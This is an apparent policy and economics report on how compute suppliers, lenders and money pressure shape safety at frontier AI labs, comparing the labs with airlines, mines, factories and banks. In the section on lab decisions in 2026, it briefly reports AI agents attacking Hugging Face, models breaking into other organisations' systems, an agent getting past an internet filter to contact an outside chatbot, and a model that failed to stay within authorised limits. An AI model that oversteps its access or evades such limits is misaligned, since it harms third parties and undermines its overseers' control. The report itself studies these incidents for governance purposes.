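Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off for a month, it would lose that fee and save little. The electricity to run a gigawatt of computers for a month costs about $50 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. SpaceX might recover some of the fee by renting the chips to someone else, but that would be hard to arrange for a single month. If the contract didn't allow the cut-off, Anthropic could also claim damages.

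Losing Anthropic's fees would matter to SpaceX. SpaceX's whole AI division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, and one month's fee from Anthropic is larger than that. Anthropic provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, before the fee reached its full level. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

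SpaceX could credibly threaten to leave for good if compute is scarce, because it could rent the chips to another lab at a similar price and lose almost nothing. The threat is less credible if demand has collapsed, since the chips might stand idle. According to Infobae, Musk responded to a November rumour that the contract would end in mid-2027 by saying that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite.

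A supplier is most powerful when one lab is short of money and its competitors are not. It can demand almost anything in return for letting the lab pay late, because other customers are waiting for the capacity. In a downturn that affects every lab, the supplier needs to keep its customers, and they can threaten to leave. Suppliers would therefore have the least influence over safety in a crisis that might lead all the labs to cut back on it at once.

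Anthropic could also protect its customers from the loss of one supplier. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes software that spreads Anthropic's work across several types of chips, partly to reduce its dependence on any single supplier. Since most of its compute goes to research, Anthropic could probably move its customer work to other suppliers, so losing SpaceX would slow the development of new models before it affected sales. That order of priorities would be reasonable for safety, but it would also encourage the lab to skimp on tests that use a lot of compute.

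### Suppliers that are also shareholders and competitors

The seven chip and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its public offering have a financial reason to prevent an accident. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the group about $2.6 billion on this purchase alone.

Most compute suppliers have more to gain from selling chips and cloud services than from owning shares in AI developers. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of a developer's shares and expects to supply over $20 billion of computing equipment. If half of those sales were profit, AMD would earn over $10 billion from them, more than twice what it could lose on the shares. A complete halt in frontier training would hurt both its sales and the value of its shares. A slower pace might protect the shares but delay the sales.

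The companies also differ greatly in how easily they could cut anyone off. Google and Microsoft run data centers that Anthropic uses directly. TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and Micron makes memory, so neither could easily stop supplying Anthropic without hurting many other customers. Nvidia could ship fewer chips to a neocloud that works for a lab, but chips already in a data center would keep working.

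Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, but it also sells Claude and uses it in its own products. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that Microsoft benefits whichever lab does better.

A supplier with this many interests might not want to use its power even when it had good evidence of danger. If Google cut off Anthropic for safety reasons, Anthropic could claim that Google was trying to weaken a competitor, and competition authorities would probably investigate. A neutral supplier's safety reasons would be more believable, but it would have less expertise and might depend more on the rent the developer pays.

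### What suppliers did about safety at the labs

No supplier is known to have come closer to a formal say over a lab's releases than Microsoft, through its Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. But Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

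OpenAI also seems to have treated the board as optional. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the board's approval. When she checked with the top lawyer, he told her he hadn't said this. The board could have worked better if either partner had been willing to delay the other's product, but both wanted to release quickly. No public account describes the board blocking a model.

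Microsoft was more careful with Grok. In May 2025, it began selling Grok 3 through its Azure cloud service, with more controls than on X. That July, Grok generated posts on X praising Hitler. The Verge reported in August that Microsoft was offering Grok 4 only to selected customers while it tested the model. Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on Azure in late September.

The extra testing may have improved what Azure's customers received, but it is hard to show that it delayed Grok 4's release there. Grok 4 reached Azure less than three months after its launch, about as long as Grok 3 had taken. Microsoft also had no power over the version on X, because xAI ran its models in its own data centers. Microsoft could decide only whether to offer Grok on Azure, which gave it much less power than a company hosting xAI's models would have had.

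After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government came close to using suppliers against a lab. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had military contracts. If the government had enforced this literally, the three companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could then have lost nearly all its compute for refusing to drop two limits on the use of its model.

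The formal designation was narrower and, according to Amodei, covered only the use of Claude in work done directly under Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon, and Google and Amazon took the same position. Microsoft also filed a brief asking the court to block the designation temporarily. The suppliers had strong commercial reasons to act this way, since they sold Claude and two of them owned large stakes in Anthropic. But in doing so they helped a lab keep a safety limit, which suggests that dependence on suppliers doesn't always make a lab less cautious.

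No compute supplier is publicly known to have suspended OpenAI, charged it more or asked for new safeguards after the Hugging Face attack. A supplier may have complained privately, but under a contract like CoreWeave's it would have had little right to do more, even if OpenAI had used the supplier's machines for the attack and broken its rules.

### Customers that suppliers cut off

Cloud companies sometimes remove customers. Amazon Web Services gave the social network Parler about a day's notice in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Over several weeks, Amazon had reported to Parler 98 posts that it said encouraged violence, and it didn't believe Parler could remove such material quickly enough. Parler sued, but a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks, until it found another host.

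In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services used by part of the Israeli military. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. The rest of the Israeli defence ministry remained a customer.

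The second case is closer to frontier AI because the harmful activity was hidden. Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acted after journalists published details it had missed, while its employees were protesting. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the data center within days of the first article, so the cut-off may have come too late to stop the surveillance.

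Both suppliers reacted to public scandals, and both could afford to lose the business. Neither customer provided a third of its supplier's revenue or owed it $110 billion over ten years. The two cases do show that a cloud company can enforce its rules of use if it has kept the right to do so. Amazon had that right over Parler, but CoreWeave gave up most of it to win OpenAI as a customer.

### Having clouds verify customers and report training runs

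A law could require compute suppliers to give the government information about their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules modelled on those for banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a certain amount of compute, keep records, and tell the government about very large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that cloud companies could protect models from theft, check a lab's claims about its compute, and cut off a developer that broke the law.

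The supplier could estimate the size of a run without reading any data:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Colossus 1, the first SpaceX data center that Anthropic rented, has about 220,000 chips. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the site needs about 13 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SpaceX could therefore tell from the rental alone that Anthropic was able to pass the threshold. It would need more information, such as the pattern of traffic between the chips, to tell whether Anthropic was training a model or serving customers.

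In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule wouldn't have covered American labs, and the department hadn't finalised it when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI a year later.

There are several objections to such schemes.

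1. **The largest labs are already known.** Nobody needs a cloud company to find out who Anthropic is. Identity checks would mainly help to catch a developer that used a false name or several shell companies.
2. **A lab can spread its work.** Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers, and each sees only its own share. A central agency would have to add the reports together, though the largest training runs still need many chips that are closely connected.
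3. **Some labs own their data centers.** Google, Meta and SpaceX would have to report on themselves. Anthropic is also moving towards chips that it leases directly and keeps in buildings run on its behalf, a plan it calls Anthropic Direct.
4. **Compute is a rough measure of danger.** Better methods let a lab build an equally capable model with less compute, so the threshold would become outdated. The Hugging Face attack also happened during an evaluation, which a report on training runs would have missed.
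5. **The reports contain valuable secrets.** A rival cloud company could learn when a lab was about to finish a new model. Strict rules on who sees the information would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to enforce them.

These objections don't seem to rule out a limited scheme. If a lab had to report its own large training runs, a supplier's record would make it harder for the lab to lie about their size. The supplier wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe, and it would have to report even when it badly needed the lab's rent. A regulator could also use existing contracts. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it suspend service to comply with a legally binding demand from an agency that oversees it, but not on its own judgement.

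### Pausing when revenue falls

Compute suppliers may affect safety more through their bills than by cutting a lab off. A lab with fixed contracts saves almost no money by pausing, but whether it can afford to pause depends on demand for its models.

A pause in training can be fairly cheap when customers want more than a lab can supply. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment," with more demand than it could serve. During a pause, Anthropic could use chips reserved for training to meet some of that demand, and the extra revenue would help pay for the delay. It would still lose later sales if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

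When demand has fallen, a lab that pauses training has no other paying use for the chips. Suppose its fixed compute contracts cost 100 a month and its revenue from customers falls from 150 to 90. Ignoring other expenses, the lab loses 10 a month whether it trains or not. A pause saves nothing and delays the new model that might win its customers back, so the managers have a strong reason to continue. If the lab could cancel a contract that accounts for 30 of the 100, it could pause, reduce its bill to 70, and have 20 left each month.

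Anthropic has a contract of this kind with SpaceX, for about $37 billion a year. That is more than a third of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic's five largest deals will cost at full size. From the spring of 2027, Anthropic could use the same clause that lets SpaceX end the contract to stop paying within months. This is Anthropic's best chance of saving money during a long pause, though the other four deals would still cost about $66 billion a year.

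The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November probably won't reduce Anthropic's payments to its suppliers at all, because it is shorter than the 90-day notice period. Anthropic can afford to keep paying during the delay while its revenue is growing and it has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz, however, had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

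Vendor financing makes a slump easier to survive. Broadcom, Google and Amazon could together provide up to $77 billion, according to UA.News. The Broadcom notes could let Anthropic keep its computers for a while without spending cash, which would reduce the need to rush a product to market. But the notes also add to its debt, which makes its owners more tempted to take big risks.

The conditions on this money also encourage a lab to keep expanding. Mint reports that Amazon will release up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. A pause in training wouldn't affect these payments if the data centers opened on schedule. If Anthropic decided to build fewer data centers, it might lose the funding just as its revenue was falling.

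Lending to a lab also gives a supplier a reason not to cut it off. If Broadcom stopped Anthropic from using its chips, Anthropic might be unable to repay the notes, and Broadcom would have to pay out on its guarantees to other lenders. Broadcom would probably be more patient with a careless lab that was still growing than with a careful one whose sales had stopped.

A contract could lower the cost of caution while still requiring the lab to pay in full. The supplier could agree to postpone some payments, and extend the term, if an independent evaluator found that a model needed more work before training continued. If SpaceX waited six months for one monthly payment of $3.1 billion, the delay would cost it about $140 million at 9% interest, which Anthropic could cover. The evaluator would need good access to the lab, and IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has already given six METR employees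 access to its internal tools and systems. Suppliers with heavy debts might still refuse, because their lenders expect the rent every month.

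## What money trouble does to safety in other industries

Frontier labs are too new to show what a lasting shortage of cash does to safety. Airlines, factories and mines have been through many downturns, and American law requires them to report accidents, injuries or pollution to government agencies. Economists have used these records to study whether companies become more dangerous when money is tight, and whether their lenders do anything about it.

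The main difficulty is that bad management can cause both financial losses and accidents, so unprofitable airlines might crash more often even if the losses didn't make them less safe. The better studies therefore follow the same company or factory over time, or look for a change in its finances that its managers didn't cause, such as a new tax law.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She asked whether an airline's operating margin, which is its profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue, predicted its accidents in the following year. Her model is

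expected accidents = number of flights × exp(β × last year's margin + other factors)

where the other factors include the length of the flights, the airline's experience and whether it flew in Alaska. If β is negative, more profitable airlines have fewer accidents.

Rose estimated β at −0.97. An airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in her data, could therefore expect about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is borderline statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with its own long-run average, so permanent differences in management quality are an unlikely explanation. A decline in management quality over time would be harder to rule out.

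The average combines different results for small and large airlines. At the smaller ones, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents, while at the largest it had no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. The accident data can't firmly establish that the groups differ, but her data on incidents, hazards that stop short of an accident, show a clear difference. Large airlines reported more incidents when their profits rose. This increase may not reflect greater danger, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

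Other airline studies have found weaker or different effects. Several earlier ones found almost no connection between finances and accidents, but they covered few accidents. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt made accidents more likely, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. Risk shifting would predict this result.

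Peter Madsen, a management researcher at BYU, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, which complicates any simple link between money trouble and safety. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. An airline slightly short of its goal may cut safety spending to reach it, but one far short has less reason to, because the savings wouldn't close the gap.

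Caskey and Ozel (2017) found something similar in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*. Companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had more workplace injuries than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. If a lab lists its shares, analysts will forecast its profits every quarter, so it could feel pressure to cut corners long before it runs short of cash.

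### Injuries, recalls and toxic chemicals

Cohn and Wardlaw had far more data, because workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes. Their study covers about 25,000 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Injuries didn't predict later debt, though they might have if the cost of accidents had forced companies to borrow. But the companies' cash and cash flow stopped predicting injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

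They then looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had but not others. The estimates below are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary tax cut on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Assumes companies could spend all those profits at home |
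| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | The affected workplaces already differed from the others |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces, in 19 companies |

Of the three events, the credit crisis is the closest to a market-wide shortage of money, but it is the least reliable test because injuries in the two groups were following different trends before it began. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the comparison several times, each time choosing workplaces that were alike in one respect. The affected workplaces always had more injuries afterwards, though in one comparison the difference could have been due to chance. Each event has its own problems, but unrelated problems are unlikely to have produced the same result three times.

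Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, using many assumptions, that each injury costs a company about $99,000 in lost value. If this is roughly right, companies that were short of cash cut safety spending that would have benefited their own shareholders. Such spending takes time to pay off, and managers find it hard to prove that it prevented anything.

However, some evidence links higher debt to better workplace safety. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule that an inspector checks. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell considerably after private equity firms bought listed companies, even though such buyouts usually add a lot of debt. Better management,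 or no longer having to meet quarterly forecasts, may have mattered more than the debt.

Money trouble puts customers at risk too. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to default, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They studied two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and also found more recalls at companies with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they happen only if a company finds a defect and decides to act, or a regulator forces it to. If companies in trouble hide defects, the true effect could be larger than the recalls suggest.

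Pollution is a better comparison than injuries to workers or customers for the harm that an AI model does to outsiders. Injured workers can demand higher pay and injured customers can buy from someone else, but people who live near a polluting factory often can't do either. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic releases by listed American companies between 1990 and 2014. They looked at three things that made money easier to get: the 2004 tax cut, rises in the value of real estate that companies could borrow against, and temporary rises in share prices when money flowed into the mutual funds that held the shares. In each case, the companies that could get money more easily had lower toxic releases. In their summary of the study, Xu and Kim put the reductions at 8 to 18%, averaging about 14%.

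The tax cut appears in both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Companies also report their own toxic releases, and might do so less accurately when they are short of money. But *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, a working paper, found the same pattern after a change in US monetary policy made funding easier to get for some companies. Their factories released fewer toxic chemicals and were more likely to invest in reducing pollution.

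The companies in Xu and Kim's study protected spending on pollution control in areas where the air failed national standards and regulators were stricter, and cut it elsewhere. Small polluters, which regulators watch less, reacted much more strongly to money trouble than large ones did. An AI lab that needed to save money might similarly keep the tests it has promised in public and drop those whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice.

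### When demand is strong

Rising prices for what a company sells can also make work more dangerous. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, which sell at world prices that no single mine controls. A higher price gives a mine more cash, which it could spend on safety, but also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. The second effect was stronger, so injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose. When a mine received more cash without this extra reason to keep producing, injuries fell.

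A lab with plenty of cash may therefore hurry too, if strong demand makes delaying a release more expensive. Studies of airlines and factories can't show whether strong demand or a shortage of cash would matter more at a frontier lab.

### What lenders did about it

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that when lenders step in after a company breaks a covenant, its workplaces become less safe because the lenders press it to cut costs. Companies that break covenants are usually in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the lenders' influence from the effects of that trouble. But the result makes sense, because the savings help the company repay its loan while workers suffer the injuries.

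An American legal dispute shows what lenders do when they could have to pay for harm caused by a borrower. In 1990, a federal appeals court whose rulings apply in Alabama, Florida and Georgia decided that a lender holding a factory as collateral could be liable for cleaning up the factory's pollution if the lender could influence how it handled waste. The average cleanup cost $30 million in 1995, and a lender could have to pay for all of it, which might be far more than it had lent. In 1996, Congress limited this liability to lenders that helped run the factory from day to day.

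In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) compared factories in those three states with factories elsewhere before and after the 1996 law. Once lenders in the three states had less to fear, pollution on the factories' own sites rose by 13.7% relative to the others, and the factories became about 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule. Their efforts to cut pollution by changing the production process fell by 36.6%. Production didn't change, and neither did air pollution that the cleanup law didn't cover, so the extra pollution didn't come from making more goods.

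The effects were stronger at companies that had a lot of debt or were close to bankruptcy, and for the most toxic chemicals. One would expect this if lenders had been watching the borrowers most likely to leave them with a bill. Bellon had no good data on the loans, so he inferred the lenders' pressure from what the borrowers did. All the affected factories were also in one part of the country, though he found no sign that its economy had changed differently from the rest of the country's after 1996.

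Bellon's evidence suggests that, for these factories at least, the lenders' attention mattered more than the cost of borrowing. Economists had disagreed about the effect of liability, with some arguing that it would make lenders charge more and leave companies with less money for pollution control. Employment rose by about 2% after the liability ended, so the weaker rule may also have had some benefits.

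In 2008, a court ruled that Apex Oil couldn't use bankruptcy to escape an order to clean up certain pollution. After a bankruptcy, money would therefore go to the cleanup before creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) explains that this gave lenders more reason to press companies near bankruptcy to pollute less. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* reports that, after the ruling, financially stressed companies with this kind of liability had to pay more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution, and reduced the relevant emissions.

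The study can't easily distinguish lenders' pressure from the owners' own reaction, because the owners also lost a way to escape the bill. Starks, a finance professor who discussed the research, pointed out that the appeals court's ruling formally applied only in its own region. An earlier study by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge covered 55 companies in that region, while the new one covered more than 700 nationwide. The larger sample is convincing only if courts and lenders elsewhere expected the same rule to apply there too.

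### When money becomes dearer for dirty companies

The borrowing costs of these companies rose and their pollution fell, but Hartzmark and Shue (2023) found the opposite in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, a study of more than 3,000 large companies. Companies with high greenhouse gas emissions emitted more relative to their revenue when money became more expensive for them. Companies that were already clean hardly improved when money became cheaper, because they had little pollution left to cut. Hartzmark and Shue think that a dirty company short of money keeps running its old plants for quick cash and puts off building cleaner ones, which take years to pay for themselves.

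They estimate changes in the cost of money largely from share prices, which also move when a company's prospects change. Emissions relative to revenue can also rise because revenue falls. Still, the result fits the evidence on injuries and toxic chemicals, and is a warning to investors who hope to make a careless lab safer by not investing in it.

The two results probably differ because the higher cost depended on different things. After the Apex ruling, a company could make its debt less risky by reducing one kind of pollution. When investors avoid an entire industry, a dirty company loses cash and gets little of it back for small improvements. Unlike a general refusal to fund AI, a safety-linked loan would reward a lab for specific improvements.

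Bankruptcy itself can improve a company's conduct. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American companies that had permits to discharge waste into rivers and other waters and eventually went bankrupt. Their discharges above the permitted limit rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then fell back to the level of much earlier years after they filed. A bankrupt company can usually stop paying its old debts for a while and has to answer to a court, and either could explain the drop. The most dangerous time for outsiders may therefore be the months when a company is still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

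### Depositors and bondholders in banking crises

Research on banks gives the best evidence on whether investors can tell safe firms from risky ones in a crisis, though it offers little evidence on harm to outsiders. In *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001) studied banks in Argentina, Chile and Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s. Depositors withdrew money from riskier banks and demanded higher interest from them. Deposit insurance didn't appear to weaken this response, perhaps because people doubted that the government would pay in full and on time.

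During the crises, deposits and interest rates also moved for reasons unrelated to each bank's condition. Depositors paid more attention to risk afterwards, so a crisis can make investors more careful, but this helps only in later crises. If lenders to AI companies react like these depositors, a lab can't count on careful conduct to protect its funding in a panic.

Investors can stop paying attention to risk when they expect a government rescue. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, studied junior bonds that American banks' parent companies issued between 1983 and 1991. Holders of junior debt should be among the first to worry about risk, but in the early years the extra yield they demanded had little to do with how risky each bank was. When the government rescued Continental Illinois, a large bank, in 1984, its parent company's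 bondholders lost nothing. Later in the decade, the government let bondholders of some failed banks' parent companies take losses, and by the end of the period yields reflected each bank's risk.

Other things also changed in those years, including the amount of trouble in American banking, which gave investors more to worry about. But *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) found a similar pattern in American bonds from a later period, 1990 to 2012. Riskier financial companies generally paid more to borrow, but this relationship was much weaker for the largest ones, which investors expected the government to save. Size made no such difference outside finance. The results suggest that the financial reforms of 2010 didn't end these expectations.

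*The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They estimated that investors thought rescues of the largest banks much less likely after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and charged those banks more for the same risk. The two studies use different methods to estimate something nobody can observe directly, so it is hard to say how much the reforms achieved. Both conclude that investors price risk less carefully when they expect someone else to cover their losses.

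Even the best of these results concern prices and withdrawals. A firm doesn't necessarily change its conduct when the price of its bonds falls, as Bliss and Flannery found with bank managers. Bellon's study of factories is stronger evidence that lenders influence conduct, because the factories' pollution changed when their lenders' liability changed.

### What carries over to AI labs

Investors and lenders seem to have been most useful for safety when they could see the danger, stood to lose money from it, didn't expect a rescue, and couldn't leave the cost to outsiders. These conditions hold only partly for frontier labs.

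| Condition | Where it held | At frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the danger | Toxic releases, which factories report by chemical | Few comparable figures, and labs choose most of what they measure |
| The financier's own money is at risk | Holders of junior bank bonds | Shareholders and junior chip lenders, but hardly senior lenders with a Broadcom guarantee |
| Nobody expects a rescue | American bank bonds by about 1990 | Probably true of neoclouds; uncertain for the leading labs |
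| The financier may have to pay for harm to others | Lenders in three states before 1996 | No known equivalent |

Frontier AI developers probably share the tendency to cut safety when cash is short. Testing for dangerous capabilities, like maintaining a machine, costs money now and may prevent something that nobody would have noticed was coming. The largest airlines and polluters reacted least to their finances, but frontier labs may not get the same protection from being very large. If regulators were the reason, labs can't expect that protection, because no agency inspects them the way the FAA inspects airlines. If easier borrowing was the reason, a lab would be protected only while investors were still eager.

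Serious AI accidents are also much rarer than the events in these studies. Rose's main sample contained nearly 1,000 airline accidents, and she could only just detect an effect. If all frontier labs together had ten comparable incidents a year, it would take about a century to collect as many. Detecting an effect three times as large would take about a ninth of the data, or roughly eleven years, by which time the models would have little in common with those of the first year. Investors therefore can't rely on accident statistics to identify careful labs and have to judge the labs' precautions directly.

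The rate of small accidents can be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed cost-cutting, although BP was very profitable at the time. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken its low rate of workplace injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. A lab could likewise reduce the number of rude or false answers its chatbot gives, which customers notice, while neglecting tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

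Delay costs a lab more than it costs most of these companies. An airline that inspects one aircraft can keep flying the others, and a factory that installs a filter still sells the same product. A lab that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival within weeks while still paying for its computers. The pressures that economists found in airlines and mines could therefore be stronger at a lab.

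Lender liability is the most promising idea to borrow from these industries, because it could work even when a guarantee protects the loan. If the law made the fully guaranteed lender in the worked example pay for the 200 of harm to other people, an early release would cost the lender 20 on average, giving it good reason to insist on the test.

Such a law would be harder to apply to AI than to factories. A bank can have a factory's soil tested before it lends, and the results should still be accurate when it makes the loan. Lenders have no equally established way to inspect a model, and the lab may change it the following month. Some would refuse to lend because they couldn't judge the risk, and a lab short of cash might then be less able to pay for safety testing. Legislators would also have to decide whether lenders to a neocloud or a special purpose vehicle are responsible for what its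 tenant does with the chips.

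## What frontier labs did with safety when money was scarce and when it was plentiful

Companies in other industries mostly became more dangerous when money ran short. If AI labs behave the same way, they should be most careful when they have plenty of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic made several large, public safety decisions in 2026, and we can compare the dates with how much money each lab held or was trying to raise. Neither was close to running out of money, so the best evidence of what developers do when money is short comes from smaller ones.

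### Seven decisions in 2026

| Date | What the lab did | Reason it gave | Cost to the lab | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | A pause by one lab alone achieves little | None | It raised $30 billion that month |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks' work on its latest models, and a longer delay to its largest planned run | Growing revenue; a listing expected within months |
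| 31 August | Anthropic announced that it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training | Its models had broken into other organisations' systems | Several weeks of some training | Over $130 billion in cash a month later |
| 12 September | OpenAI postponed its stock market listing to 2027 | Safety | Later access to public investors | About to seek private money |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access | Unknown, as it set no end date | Seeking at least $30 billion |
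| 28 September | News emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | Sales from a model planned for October | The same fundraising |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks, and the work of over 100 staff | Record share sale eleven days earlier |

In February, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants for more capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual argument for this position, which Fudan University summarises, is that a lab that stops while others continue falls behind without making AI safer.

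OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

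KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a nearly finished model is expensive because the lab has already paid to train it.

The postponed listing is harder to count as a safety measure, because it doesn't make any model safer. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman cited safety when he announced the delay. Staying private might protect OpenAI from pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, but it also lets the company avoid publishing a prospectus that describes its incidents. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, but according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, some sceptics think both companies had financial reasons to delay, such as the rising cost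 of computing.

In November, Anthropic announced safety and security measures along with the delay of its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving over 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, after already moving dozens. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model in research to improve later ones, though it could still use the model for safety research during that time.

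The delay probably cost Anthropic little cash. At the rate it spent in the first half of 2026, six weeks of computing for research and other internal work cost about $1.4 billion, roughly half a percent of the money it had after the listing. The delay did more harm to its competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

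Even so, Anthropic was developing AI much faster than before. ABC News reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, it would match a year of its earlier progress in six months. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, matching that year would take only about seven and a half months.

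### Does money buy caution?

If having more money makes labs more cautious, we would expect them to tighten their safety rules after raising it and relax them when it runs low. If incidents and the actions of employees, governments and rivals matter more, we would expect safety decisions to follow those events regardless of a lab's finances.

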